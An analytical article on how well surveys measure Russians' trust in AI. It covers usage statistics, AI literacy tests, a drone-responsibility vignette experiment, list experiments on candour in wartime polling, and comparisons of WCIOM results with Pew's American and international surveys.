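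Grigorenko's figure might originally have described AI users rather than citizens. Three days before his interview, ComNews' *70% россиян используют бесплатные ИИ-решения* (2026) reported a survey by the advertising company MTS AdTech and an AI industry alliance. Of the respondents, 23% used only free Russian services, 17% used only free foreign ones, 30% used both, and another 30% had paid for AI. These shares add up to 100%, so the survey apparently covered only AI users. At least 53% of respondents used Russian services, which could be as little as 38% of all adults.

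Even if the number is roughly right, it is weak evidence of quality. Geoboost's director, Nikita Khudov, attributes Alisa AI's reach to Yandex putting the chat inside its search page and browser. He estimates that the average user makes 5.3 requests a week, compared with 25 messages for the average ChatGPT user worldwide. Requests and messages may not be quite equivalent, but the nearly fivefold difference suggests that many people use Alisa AI because it is built into products they already use.

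People also seem to choose services according to the task. In WCIOM's poll, they mostly used Alisa AI to look for information (71%) and get everyday advice (46%). For writing and editing texts, working with data and explaining difficult topics, they usually turned to DeepSeek.

Businesses that paid to use models on Yandex's cloud platform sent more than a third of their text to Chinese models in the first half of 2026, though they could easily have used Yandex's own. Yandex's models processed 54% of the text, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek processed 21.2% and 13.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Price was one reason customers chose the Chinese models, so the shares don't reflect quality alone.

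### Why use is weak evidence of trust

The simplest reason people can use AI without trusting it is that they check its answers. In geoboost's research, 96% rechecked AI's recommendations. WCIOM and Mediascope would count a student who checks a chatbot's answer in her textbook the same way as a classmate who just copies the answer, although only the classmate relied on AI to be right.

Let p be the chance a person gives to an AI's answer being wrong, L the loss if she acts on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking it. If checking would reveal any error, acting without a check makes sense only when

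p × L < c, or p < c / L

Suppose a user asks an AI when the last train leaves. Checking the railway's site takes one minute, and missing the train would delay her by three hours. If she goes to the station without checking, she must think the chance of an error is below 1 in 180. Now suppose she asks for a film. Reading reviews would take five minutes, and a bad film would waste twenty before she turned it off. Watching it without checking shows only that she thinks the chance of a bad recommendation is below one in four. If she does check, she may find the AI useful for suggestions even if she thinks it is wrong half the time.

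The formula shows why the number of users is such weak evidence of trust. In most of the popular uses, a mistake does little harm or is easy to notice. People don't actually make such calculations, and some skip the check out of laziness.

Alisa AI's placement beside the search box weakens the evidence further. Someone who opened it once in September because it appeared there counts towards its monthly audience just as much as someone who used it every morning. AI services accounted for only 1.3% of the time Russians spent online that month. Placement quite possibly also explains much of the unexpected growth since 2024, because people who would never have looked for a chatbot now find one in a browser they already had.

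Use of AI at work can also be a misleading measure of trust. Of Russians who use AI in their work, 62% apply it to practically all their tasks, according to the research centre NAFI in CNews' *62% россиян, использующих ИИ в работе, применяют его практически во всех рабочих задачах* (2026). Another survey, reported in Sostav.ru's *73% россиян стали чаще использовать нейросети в работе за последние полгода* (2026), found that 66% had begun to delegate more work tasks to AI. But an employee may use AI because her manager expects it, or because colleagues who use it finish sooner. "Delegating" a report can also mean having AI draft it and then correcting every paragraph, so that the employee still decides what it says.

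Frequent voluntary use suggests that a person finds AI right often enough to be useful, since someone who thought every answer was worthless would stop asking unless an employer insisted. That person may still not trust AI with their health or savings. Avoiding AI does not prove distrust either, since 30% of Ozon's respondents in October said they did not need its help with personal matters.

### What use would be better evidence

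In geoboost's research, 45% had bought something on AI's advice at least once, but only 5% did so regularly. Regular buying is a better indicator of trust, because these buyers have kept spending money on AI's advice after seeing how earlier advice turned out. Some of them still compared the product elsewhere before paying.

Companies could directly measure how much customers rely on AI without checking it. For example, a shopping assistant that places orders could have a setting that requires customers to confirm each one. The share of customers who turn this setting off, and the largest sum they let the assistant spend, would show how much they trust it with their money. The setting would have to be on by default, because otherwise many customers would leave it off without noticing.

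Banks could learn something similar by offering help-line customers a chatbot and a human operator with the same waiting time. At present, a customer may pick the chatbot just to avoid a long wait. If the waits were equal, the choice would better indicate which one the customer expects to solve the problem. The bank could then compare choices for a forgotten password with choices for a disputed payment.

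Researchers could also learn from what people do after a chatbot makes a mistake. Suppose it gives someone the wrong dose for a houseplant fertiliser, and he keeps asking it about plants but starts checking the numbers. His recorded use would stay the same even though his trust had fallen. The service could detect this only if it also recorded whether he opened the sources behind the answers. It would still miss checks made elsewhere, such as a phone call to a relative, so researchers would also need to ask the same people what they checked.

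## Tests and experiments on knowledge, responsibility and candour

Some people trust AI because they know what it does well, and others because they have never noticed a mistake in its output. A poll can distinguish these groups only if it also measures what respondents know about AI.

### Self-rated skill and tested skill

Davydov and Fedorov (2026), in *Measurement of AI Literacy of Russian Adults*, tried to measure skill across the whole adult population. In WCIOM's Sputnik telephone survey, 1,600 people rated their own proficiency with five types of AI tool on a five-point scale, and the researchers combined the ratings into an index. They found that skill differs between social groups and concluded that AI is spreading "from below", which seems to mean that people start using it on their own before an employer or the state introduces it.

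Davydov and Fedorov call this AI literacy, but respondents rated their own skills and were not tested. A pensioner who asks a smart speaker for the weather every morning may give herself five out of five, while a programmer who knows how often chatbots invent sources may give himself three. Any link between such an index and trust would be hard to interpret, because confident people may rate both themselves and AI highly.

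Fedorov is WCIOM's general director and the study uses WCIOM's own telephone sample, so it isn't an outside check on WCIOM's polls.

In *Между интересом и умением* ("Between interest and skill"), HSE researchers Ivanova, Tarasova and Talov (2025) surveyed 2,831 students at ten selective Russian universities, using 17 statements about AI. They then invited the students to write a request asking a chatbot for an advertisement for a university's online courses. The instructions contained eight requirements, and students got a point for each one they included in their own words. ChatGPT marked the answers, and two experts who marked a tenth of them mostly agreed with its marks.

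The typical score was three out of eight, although students rated their experience with AI quite highly.

| Attitude | Correlation with test score | Correlation with self-rated experience |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experience | 0.20 | – |
| Interest in AI | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Belief in AI's future value | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Awareness of AI's risks | −0.02 | −0.07 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. Self-rated experience and the test score have a correlation of 0.20, which, when squared, shows that they share only 4% of their variation. The correlation is low partly because the measurements are imprecise. The two scales had reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.69, and dividing 0.20 by √(0.83 × 0.69) gives about 0.26, the correlation expected from perfectly reliable scales, which would still mean only 7% shared variation.

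Students who consider themselves experienced with AI think much better of it than other students do, but those who write good prompts think only slightly better of it. HSE found nationally that people who know how to use AI are more willing to delegate tasks to it. If respondents judged their own skill, this result may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

The test has several weaknesses. Only 1,080 students (38%) chose to do the task, which was unpaid. Longer requests scored higher, so a student who knew how to instruct a chatbot but was too bored to write much would have done badly. Students at selective universities also probably differ less in skill than adults in general, which tends to weaken correlations.

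A bigger problem for the study of trust is that writing a good request and noticing a bad answer are different skills. Researchers could instead show people ten chatbot answers, four of them wrong, and ask which they would act on. Someone who would act on all ten trusts AI too much, and someone who would act on none trusts it too little. The results would show whether knowledge makes people trust AI more or, as seems more likely, just makes them better at choosing when to trust it.

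### Whom people hold responsible when AI acts

In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign each respondent to read one version of a short story. The versions differ in one detail, such as whether a person or a machine acts. If average answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to that detail.

Zernova and Rodionova (2025), in *Lay Attribution of Agency and Responsibility to AI and Remotely Piloted Drones*, used this method to study military drones. They varied three things:

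- The actor was a person, a remotely piloted drone or a drone with AI.
- The mission was one of seven military ones, from an air attack to peacekeeping, or a non-military one, collecting soil on the Moon.
- The actor belonged to the respondent's own country or to its opponent.

Rodionova works at HSE. The design gives 3 × 8 × 2 = 48 stories. Each of 1,103 respondents read eight, chosen at random, and rated from 0 to 10 how independently the actor behaved and how responsible it was. The respondents, aged 18 to 54 with an average age of 31.5, took part in March 2023 through Toloka, a platform set up by Yandex where people do small online tasks for pay.

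| Comparison | Difference in independence | Difference in responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Person compared with remotely piloted drone | +4.0 | +6.0 |
| Person compared with AI drone | +3.1 | +5.7 |
| AI drone compared with remotely piloted drone | +0.9 | +0.3 |

A difference of nearly six points on a ten-point scale is very large, and no other factor in the stories had a comparable effect. Respondents saw their own side as 0.2 points more independent than the enemy. The type of mission had no detectable effect on responsibility, even though the missions included a suicide attack and digging on the Moon.

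Respondents rated a drone with AI 0.9 points more independent than one without it, but only 0.3 points more responsible. The responsibility score may have widened the gap between people and drones, because it averaged two questions, one of them about how aware the actor was of the consequences. Someone could rate a drone at zero on awareness simply as a matter of fact. But respondents answered the two questions so similarly that scoring them separately would probably not change the results much.

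Zernova and Rodionova asked about only one actor in each story, so it is unclear whether respondents who didn't blame the drone would have blamed its operator, a commander, the programmers or nobody. The researchers suspect that people shift some responsibility from humans to autonomous drones, but acknowledge that their design can't show this.

People who trusted drones more also gave higher responsibility ratings, but the link was weak. Ratings rose by about 0.9 points from the bottom to the top of the seven-point trust scale. This estimate also covers the stories about human soldiers, so part of it may come from people who tend to pick high numbers whatever the question.

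The experiment provides little evidence about trust in everyday AI, because holding something responsible is different from trusting it. People trust lifts, for example, without thinking a lift could be guilty of anything. Most people also have no experience of military drones, and the respondents answered during a war in which both sides used them heavily.

The results suggest one reason why 82% of respondents in WCIOM's July poll wanted AI only as a helper. They may think a machine can't bear responsibility for a decision. A civilian version of the experiment could test this. In one story a bank clerk would refuse a loan, in another the clerk would follow a program's recommendation to refuse it, and in a third the program would refuse it alone. Respondents would say who was responsible and whether they would accept the decision. If naming a manager who answers for the program's mistakes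 made people much readier to accept its decision, accountability would matter more than the program's accuracy.

### How a list experiment works

Since 2022 there has been more reason to doubt that people in Russia tell pollsters what they think. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the authorities made spreading information that contradicts official sources a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison (Rosenfeld 2022, *Survey Research in Russia*).

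A list experiment lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer. An example about AI could work like this:

1. Researchers divide 2,000 people at random into two groups of 1,000.
2. People in one group see three harmless statements, such as "I drink coffee every day". They say how many are true of them, but not which. The average is 1.30.
3. People in the other group see the same three statements plus "I trust AI". Their average is 1.82.
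4. The researchers subtract one average from the other and get 0.52, so about 52% trust AI.

The subtraction works because people were assigned to the groups at random. Without the extra statement, both groups would have averaged about 1.30, so the additional 520 "true" answers must come from the statement about AI. Researchers can't tell what an individual thinks of AI unless that person says that none or all of the four statements are true. If 60% say they trust AI when researchers ask directly, the eight-point gap may reflect people who say they trust it but don't.

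The price of this secrecy is precision, because differences in coffee drinking and the like add noise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9²/1,000 + 0.9²/1,000) = 0.079

or 7.9 points, compared with 2.2 points for a direct question to all 2,000 people. The eight-point gap in the example could therefore be due to chance.

### What Russians may hide about politics

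Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, ran a list experiment with 3,000 Toloka users on 4 April 2022. The list contained payments to poor families, legal same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion, and half the respondents also saw "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine". When asked directly, 68% said they supported those actions, while the list experiment produced an estimate of 53%.

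In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real* (2023), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues found an even larger gap for the president. But they also tried the method on politicians Russians have no obvious reason to fear discussing, such as Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

| Subject and type of list | Date | Support, asked directly | Support, from list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War in Ukraine, policies | April 2022 | 68% | 53% | 15 |
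| Putin, past leaders | June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Putin, everyday statements | June 2022 | 84% | 55% | 29 |
| Castro, foreign leaders | June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |
| Castro, everyday statements | June 2022 | 54% | 23% | 31 |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |

Frye and colleagues think that people undercount when a list gets longer, which lowers the estimate whatever the subject. The alternative, that a fifth of Russians secretly dislike Brezhnev and are afraid to say so, is hard to believe. Putin's gap is seven points larger than Castro's with the lists of leaders and two points smaller with the everyday statements, and chance could easily produce either difference. They conclude that Putin is probably about as popular as polls suggest, though they can't rule out some insincerity.

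Undercounting may explain some of the 15 points for the war too, but it doesn't easily explain another of Chapkovski and Schaub's results. Among respondents who avoid risks, support was 66% when they were asked directly and 46% when estimated from the list, while the method made little difference among those more willing to take risks. Fear is a more natural explanation for this than cautious people being worse at counting. Some Russians therefore probably do hide opposition to the war, though it is unclear how many.

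A simpler approach is to let respondents say that they are unsure or prefer not to answer. Re: Russia (2025), an analysis site, reports on polls about the war that offered these options. The share who chose one of them rose from 31% in the first year of the war to 39% in the most recent year, while declared support fell from about 62% to 50%. A pollster who doesn't offer these options may record some of these people as supporters.

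### Who refuses to take part

Frightened people can also refuse to be interviewed. Rosenfeld found no sign that this became more common in the first months of the full-scale war. Refusals in the Levada Center's face-to-face surveys stayed about the same from January 2021 to July 2022, and other research found no increase at FOM or WCIOM. The share who declined to rate Putin didn't rise either. Rosenfeld knew of no case in which the authorities had taken action against someone for their survey answers.

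In the summer of 2022, Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested whether warning people about possible police surveillance changed who took part. The warning made little difference. Many people did not pay attention to it, and those who did seem to have already assumed that the state might be watching.

The share of young people in WCIOM's telephone polls fell from about 7% to 6%, which hardly affects the results of a question about AI. If young people's trust is 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's, this drop lowers the overall figure by 0.2 points, and weighting can correct for it.

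All this evidence is from 2022. A steady refusal rate shows only that the problem hasn't grown. The rate can still be high, and in every year the people who refuse can differ from those who answer.

### Are answers about AI more candid?

Fear of answering candidly is probably a minor problem in polls about AI, because nobody risks prison for saying that chatbots make mistakes. In 2024, 38% of respondents told WCIOM that they distrusted AI, which would be unlikely if people were afraid to contradict the state on this subject.

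People can also answer insincerely to fit in. Chapkovski and Schaub later found that 87% of people who got most of their news from television said they supported the war when asked directly, but in the list experiment, their support was about the same as everyone else's. State media present AI as a national achievement, so some viewers may say they trust it because that seems to be expected. The effect is likely to be much smaller than for the war, since few people would treat trust in AI as a test of patriotism.

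People can also feel pressure to underreport their use of AI. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students how much they and their fellow students used AI. Students reported much more use by others than by themselves, and the researchers think many were ashamed to admit their own. The 30-point gap could also mean that students overestimate what others do, as the American broadcaster KQED points out. In Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agreed that people might exaggerate their use in workplaces where employers want them to use AI. Russian students could therefore underreport their use while Russian civil servants exaggerate theirs.

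Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, applied the list method to AI use. They asked 2,500 paid survey-takers in the United States, Britain and Canada whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. When asked directly, 11% said yes. The list method put the figure at 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. On its own, this would suggest that people are candid about using AI even when they might have broken a rule.

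But the researchers also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other survey-takers, all of whom used it at least weekly, and found that 68% had used it on a study. About 63% of the people in the survey were weekly users. If 68% of them had also used it on a study, at least 43% of the whole sample should have said yes, three times the list experiment's estimate. The 408 may have been unusual, as they had completed some 1,700 studies each and so had many chances to use ChatGPT. Even so, many people must have forgotten, not counted asking ChatGPT a single question as "help", or lied despite the secrecy. A list experiment can't correct for any of these, so its agreement with a direct question is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems.

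Participants in the same study had used ChatGPT to help with only 1% of the studies they completed. This is somewhat reassuring for online polls, where respondents could have a chatbot write their answers. If Russian panels are similar, such answers could change a figure for trust in AI by at most one percentage point.

A Russian list experiment on trust in AI would still be worthwhile, with a harmless item such as trust in weather forecasts to measure undercounting. It would need several thousand respondents to detect a five-point gap. It could also backfire, because methods meant to protect people can confuse them or make a question seem more sensitive, as *The Social Desirability Atlas* (2025) warns. Respondents who would openly tell an interviewer what they think of chatbots may wonder why the pollster is protecting their privacy.

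Refusals are probably a larger source of error than insincerity, and a list experiment can't help with them because it reaches only people who agree to answer. Suppose 70% of the people WCIOM calls refuse, and trust in AI is ten points lower among them than among those who answer. The poll would then overstate trust by 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, almost three times its margin of error. Both assumptions are invented but plausible. People who refuse because they fear scams or worry about their data have reasons to be wary of AI too, but some people refuse because they are busy at work, and they may use AI every day and like it.

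WCIOM could learn more about people who refuse its surveys by calling them back. If those who agree only on the fourth call trust AI less than those who agree on the first, people who never agree probably trust it less still. WCIOM could also text them a single question about whether they trust AI. Many would ignore it, but even a few hundred replies would give some idea of whether refusals make trust look higher or lower than it is.

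## Comparisons with the United States and other countries

Russians are half as likely as Americans to be mainly worried about AI, but the two publics largely agree on where it should not be used. This comparison draws on an online poll of 1,600 adults that WCIOM ran on 9 and 10 May 2026 and published on 22 June. The poll repeated questions that the Pew Research Center had asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025. The table combines WCIOM's release, reports by TASS and the business news agency Prime, and the American results in Pew Research Center (2025).

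| Answer | Russians polled | Americans | Possible range for all Russian adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| More worried than excited by AI's spread | 25% | 50% | 23–32% |
| More excited than worried | 21% | 10% | 19–28% |
| Equally worried and excited | 47% | 38% | 43–52% |
| AI's benefits to society are high | 41% | 25% | 37–46% |
| AI's risks to society are high | 52% | 57% | 47–56% |
| Deal with AI almost constantly | 19% | 5% | 17–26% |
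| AI should play a big role in detecting financial crime | 61% | 35% | 56–65% |
| No role for AI in choosing jurors | 38% | 47% | 35–44% |
| No role in governing the country | 59% | 60% | 54–63% |
| No role in advising people about faith | 73% | 73% | 66–75% |
| Would think less of a candidate whose speech AI wrote | 68% | 71% | 62–71% |
| Would think less of a news article AI wrote | 45% | 56% | 41–50% |
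| Would think less of a treatment AI recommended | 44% | 45% | 40–49% |

Russians were less pessimistic about AI than Americans, but slightly more of them were worried than excited, and almost half felt both equally. More Russians also rated AI's risks as high than rated its benefits as high. WCIOM's headline, that AI worries Americans and inspires Russians, therefore overstates Russian enthusiasm.

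### Are the two polls comparable?

The gaps in worry, excitement, perceived benefits and support for using AI to detect financial crime are too large for differences in method to explain. The gaps on jurors and news articles are probably real but could be much smaller than they look. Differences in method could easily explain the five-point gap on risks, and question wording may explain much of the gap in constant use. Chance alone could produce differences of about three points, so the results on governing, faith, speeches and treatment show no clear difference.

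WCIOM describes both of its samples as internet users, but Pew's represents all American adults. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pew recruits its panel by post from a random sample of home addresses and interviewed 181 people by telephone. The last column of the table gives a range for all Russian adults to allow for this difference, again assuming that 91% of them are online. The lower figure is the share if nobody offline would give the answer, and the higher one is the share if everybody offline would. Even if every offline Russian were worried about AI, the national share would be only 32%, against 50% of Americans. The share who rate the risks as high, however, could reach 56%, almost the American figure.

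Most people never join a survey panel, even one recruited at random. After refusals and dropouts at every stage, Pew's survey had a cumulative response rate of 3%. WCIOM's panel must also miss many people, and those it misses may be warier of AI. But if half of Russians would never join, 75% of that half would have to be worried to close the gap by bringing the national share to 50%. That is three times the share among those who answered.

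A smaller bias, toward people who are often online and follow AI, is quite likely. WCIOM collected its answers in two days, over the Victory Day holiday, so it would have missed people who seldom check their messages. Pew's international surveys found more excitement about AI among people who are online almost constantly. Prime reports that 59% of Russians considered themselves well informed about AI, compared with the 47% of Americans who told Pew they had heard or read a lot about it. Either Russians hear an unusual amount about AI or the panel over-represents people who follow the subject.

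The eleven months between the polls make little difference to the results on worry. Pew asked the question again in June 2026 with the same wording (questionnaire in Pew Research Center, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more worried than excited, 9% were more excited than worried, and 37% were equally worried and excited. Using the newer poll would widen the gap in worry from 25 to 27 points.

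Translation could matter more. WCIOM's release uses *trevozhit* and *voodushevlyaet*, which are closer to "alarms" and "inspires" than to Pew's "concerned" and "excited". If the questionnaire used these words, some mildly concerned Russians may have chosen the middle answer instead. But even if the nine points by which the Russian middle group exceeds the American one were all added to the worried group, the worried share of Russians would be only 34%. The stronger positive word should also have made Russians less likely to choose the positive answer, yet twice as many Russians as Americans chose it.

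Pew's question on financial crime offered the answers "a big role", "a small role", "no role at all" and "not sure". TASS describes the Russian answer as "a significant role", which may be a little easier to agree to. Another 35% of Americans chose "a small role". About three quarters of them would have had to choose "a significant role" if offered it for the American figure to reach 61%, which is hard to believe.

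Leaving out "not sure" answers would also change the results. Among Americans who gave an opinion, 29% rated the benefits as high and 42% wanted a big role for AI in detecting financial crime, both still well below the Russian shares. But 69% of Americans with an opinion wanted AI to have no role in governing the country. If WCIOM didn't let people say they were unsure, Americans are more opposed to this than Russians, and the near-identical figures for the two countries are a coincidence. WCIOM probably did allow unsure answers, because its three answers on worry and excitement add up to only 93%.

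The figures for constant use are the least reliable. Russian speakers often say *postoyanno* ("constantly") when they mean "regularly". WCIOM's 19% implies that at least 17% of adults deal with AI almost constantly, but Mediascope's figure for daily use was only 12%. Some respondents may have counted AI in search or maps, which Pew's question about "interacting" with AI also allows. When asked only about chatbots, 4% of Americans said they used them almost constantly, according to Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*.

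### Other pairs of polls

Polls conducted without WCIOM also suggest that Russians are more favourable to AI than Americans are. HSE's August survey found 41% of Russians positive about AI's influence and 11% negative. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), as reported by the Russian news site APN, 16% considered AI's effect on society beneficial and 40% considered it harmful. The questions weren't identical, but a difference in wording is unlikely to explain why the balance of opinion is reversed.

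An earlier WCIOM poll, which repeated a Pew question about medicine, found a smaller difference. According to bizon.ru, 49% of Russians and 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment advice, while 40% of Russians and 39% of Americans would be comfortable. The share of Russians who were uncomfortable was lower mainly because more Russians gave neither answer. Among those who chose one of the two, 55% of Russians and 61% of Americans were uncomfortable.

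Offering a middle answer lowers the share of people counted as worried, just as it lowered the share counted as trusting AI in Ozon's survey. In September 2026, RIA Novosti reported a CNN poll in which three quarters of Americans felt more fear and concern about AI than hope and excitement. Pew's figure three months earlier was 52%. If CNN offered no middle answer, the difference would mean that about 62% of the Americans who felt both equally leaned towards worry. If Russians in the middle leaned the same way, the same question would find 54% of all Russians worried, and WCIOM could have reported that most Russians fear AI.

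### Russia beside other countries

Comparing Russia with the United States makes Russia look more unusual than it is. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries about their worry and excitement over AI, and in no country were people more worried than in the United States (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Pew did not include Russia, but WCIOM asked Russians the same question, so the results can be roughly compared.

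| Country | More worried | Both equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% |
| Poland | 37% | 42% | 15% |
| Median of 25 countries | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Hungary | 33% | 47% | 18% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Turkey | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| Russia (WCIOM, 2026) | 25% | 47% | 21% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% |
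| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |

Russia would have a smaller share of people worried about AI than 21 of the 25 countries, and a larger share excited about it than all but Israel, South Korea and Sweden. But Germany differs from Russia by only four points on each measure. Pew's telephone survey of Germans included people who are offline, and the share of Germans who are worried falls within the possible range for all Russian adults (23–32%). If WCIOM had compared Russians with Germans, it might well have concluded that they feel much the same about AI.

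Pew repeated the question in a survey of 37 countries published in September 2026. According to APN's summary, the share of people who were worried was highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (both 52%), and Canada (50%). Excitement outweighed worry in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh. APN mentions more than 20 countries but gives no figure for Russia. A Russian site would be unlikely to omit one, so Pew probably didn't survey Russia this time either.

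In the same survey, more than half of people in each of nine countries, including Japan, Germany and France, said they heard or read a lot about AI. WCIOM's 59% is higher than any country's share in 2025, when Japan led with 53%. It stands out less against the 2026 results but is still high enough to suggest that the people on WCIOM's panel were rather engaged.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford University's AI institute HAI, summarizes two other large international surveys, neither of which lists Russia among its countries. The polling company Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in 2025 and also supplied data for China. Overall, 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, while 52% said these products made them nervous. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, and 53% of employees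 said they trusted AI for work.

The lack of Russian data in the Melbourne and KPMG survey is the most serious gap for measuring Russians' trust in AI, because the survey asked about trust itself. Its 53% figure covers only employees' trust in AI for work, so it is not directly comparable with the 52% WCIOM found in 2024. Without Russian answers to Melbourne's question, nobody can say whether Russia resembles North America and most of Europe, where trust was mostly between 40% and 48%, or India and China, where it was much higher.

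If Russia joined such a survey online, some doubts would remain. Stanford HAI warns that online samples in emerging economies can over-represent young, urban and educated people, and that Nigeria's did. Unrepresentative samples may therefore explain part of the enthusiasm these surveys find outside the West, as with Ozon's 61%.

### Why do Russians worry less?

Valery Fedorov, the head of WCIOM, thinks Russians are relaxed about AI because they don't believe it can replace them at work. In June 2026 he told RIA Novosti that Americans and western Europeans see AI practically, as a threat to their jobs, while Russians consider themselves unique. He expected the Russian attitude to last quite a long time. In November he told the agency that practically everyone in Russia thinks this way, called the belief an illusion, and predicted that people would become more afraid once they lost it. He gave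 no survey figures on either occasion.

A quarter of respondents in VTB's February survey, reported by www1.ru, feared that AI would replace them within five to ten years, so confidence in keeping one's job is not close to universal in Russia. Nor is it specific to Russia. In the Ipsos survey, 56% of respondents across all countries thought AI was not likely to replace their job within five years, and about 37% thought it very or somewhat likely. Russians may be somewhat more confident than average, but VTB asked about fear and Ipsos about likelihood, so the wording of the questions could also explain the difference.

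Americans certainly expect AI to cost jobs. McClain and Park report that 71% foresee fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A Gallup poll that asked about the next ten years put the share at 79%, according to Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*. But expecting job losses in the country is different from fearing for one's own job, and it doesn't seem to be the main source of American worry. Pew asked Americans who rated AI's risks as high to give their main reason in their own words:

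- 27% said that AI erodes human abilities and connections.
- 18% mentioned harm to accurate information.
- 17% mentioned losing control of AI.
- 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses.
- 9% mentioned jobs.

Only one in eleven named jobs, far fewer than would be expected if fear for jobs explained why Americans are anxious and Russians are calm, though some who gave another reason surely worry about work too. According to TASS, people in both countries mostly fear losing the ability to think for themselves, communicate and create.

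Changes among Americans of different ages don't fit Fedorov's explanation very well either. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% between 2024 and 2026, and the worried share rose from 39% to 55%, as he would predict. But among those aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while the worried share fell from 56% to 47%. South Korea fits his explanation even less well. There, 76% expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, the joint highest share APN reports, but more people are excited by AI than worried about it. South Koreans can evidently feel positive about AI without thinking their jobs are safe, and the same may be true of Russians.

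AI use differs too little between the two countries to explain much of why Russians are more positive about AI than Americans. HSE found users more favourable than non-users, but APN reports that 49% of Americans used chatbots in 2026, not far below Mediascope's monthly figure of 55% for Russians. American use had risen from 33% in 2024 without reducing worry. Young Americans use AI the most, Gizmodo reports, with 66% of those under 30 using it, yet a majority of them are now mainly worried.

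Fedorov also said that people mostly use AI for entertainment, such as making funny videos. This could make AI seem harmless, but in WCIOM's own July survey people mainly used Alisa AI for information and everyday advice.

Trust in government is a more promising explanation. Poushter and colleagues found that people enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In India, 89% trusted their country to do so and only 19% were mainly worried about AI. In Greece, the shares were 22% and 47%. Americans were split, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not. In the Ipsos survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. People who expect the state to prevent the worst harms have less reason to worry, although people who like AI may also be less critical of how their government handles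 it.

The surveys that asked about regulation did not include Russia, so it is unknown whether this applies there. WCIOM could ask Russians about regulation, but they may well be less candid about their government than about chatbots. A high Russian figure would therefore be harder to interpret than a high Indian or Greek one.

It may be more useful to ask why Americans worry so much. In December 2022, 38% were mainly worried about AI. By the following August the share was 52%, and it has hardly changed since. If Russian opinion was the same in 2022 as in 2026, the gap in worry was only 13 points in December 2022, and about half of today's gap comes from the rise in American worry over those eight months. A lasting belief among Russians that they are irreplaceable couldn't explain such a sudden change. ChatGPT's release just before the rise is an obvious possible cause, but it also reached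 many countries that remained much less worried.

WCIOM could test Fedorov's explanation fairly cheaply by asking Russians whether AI could do their own job, along with Pew's question about worry and excitement. If those who think AI could replace them were no more worried than the rest, the explanation would fail. If they were much more worried, WCIOM could work out how many Russians would have to lose confidence that AI can't replace them before the country became as worried as the United States.
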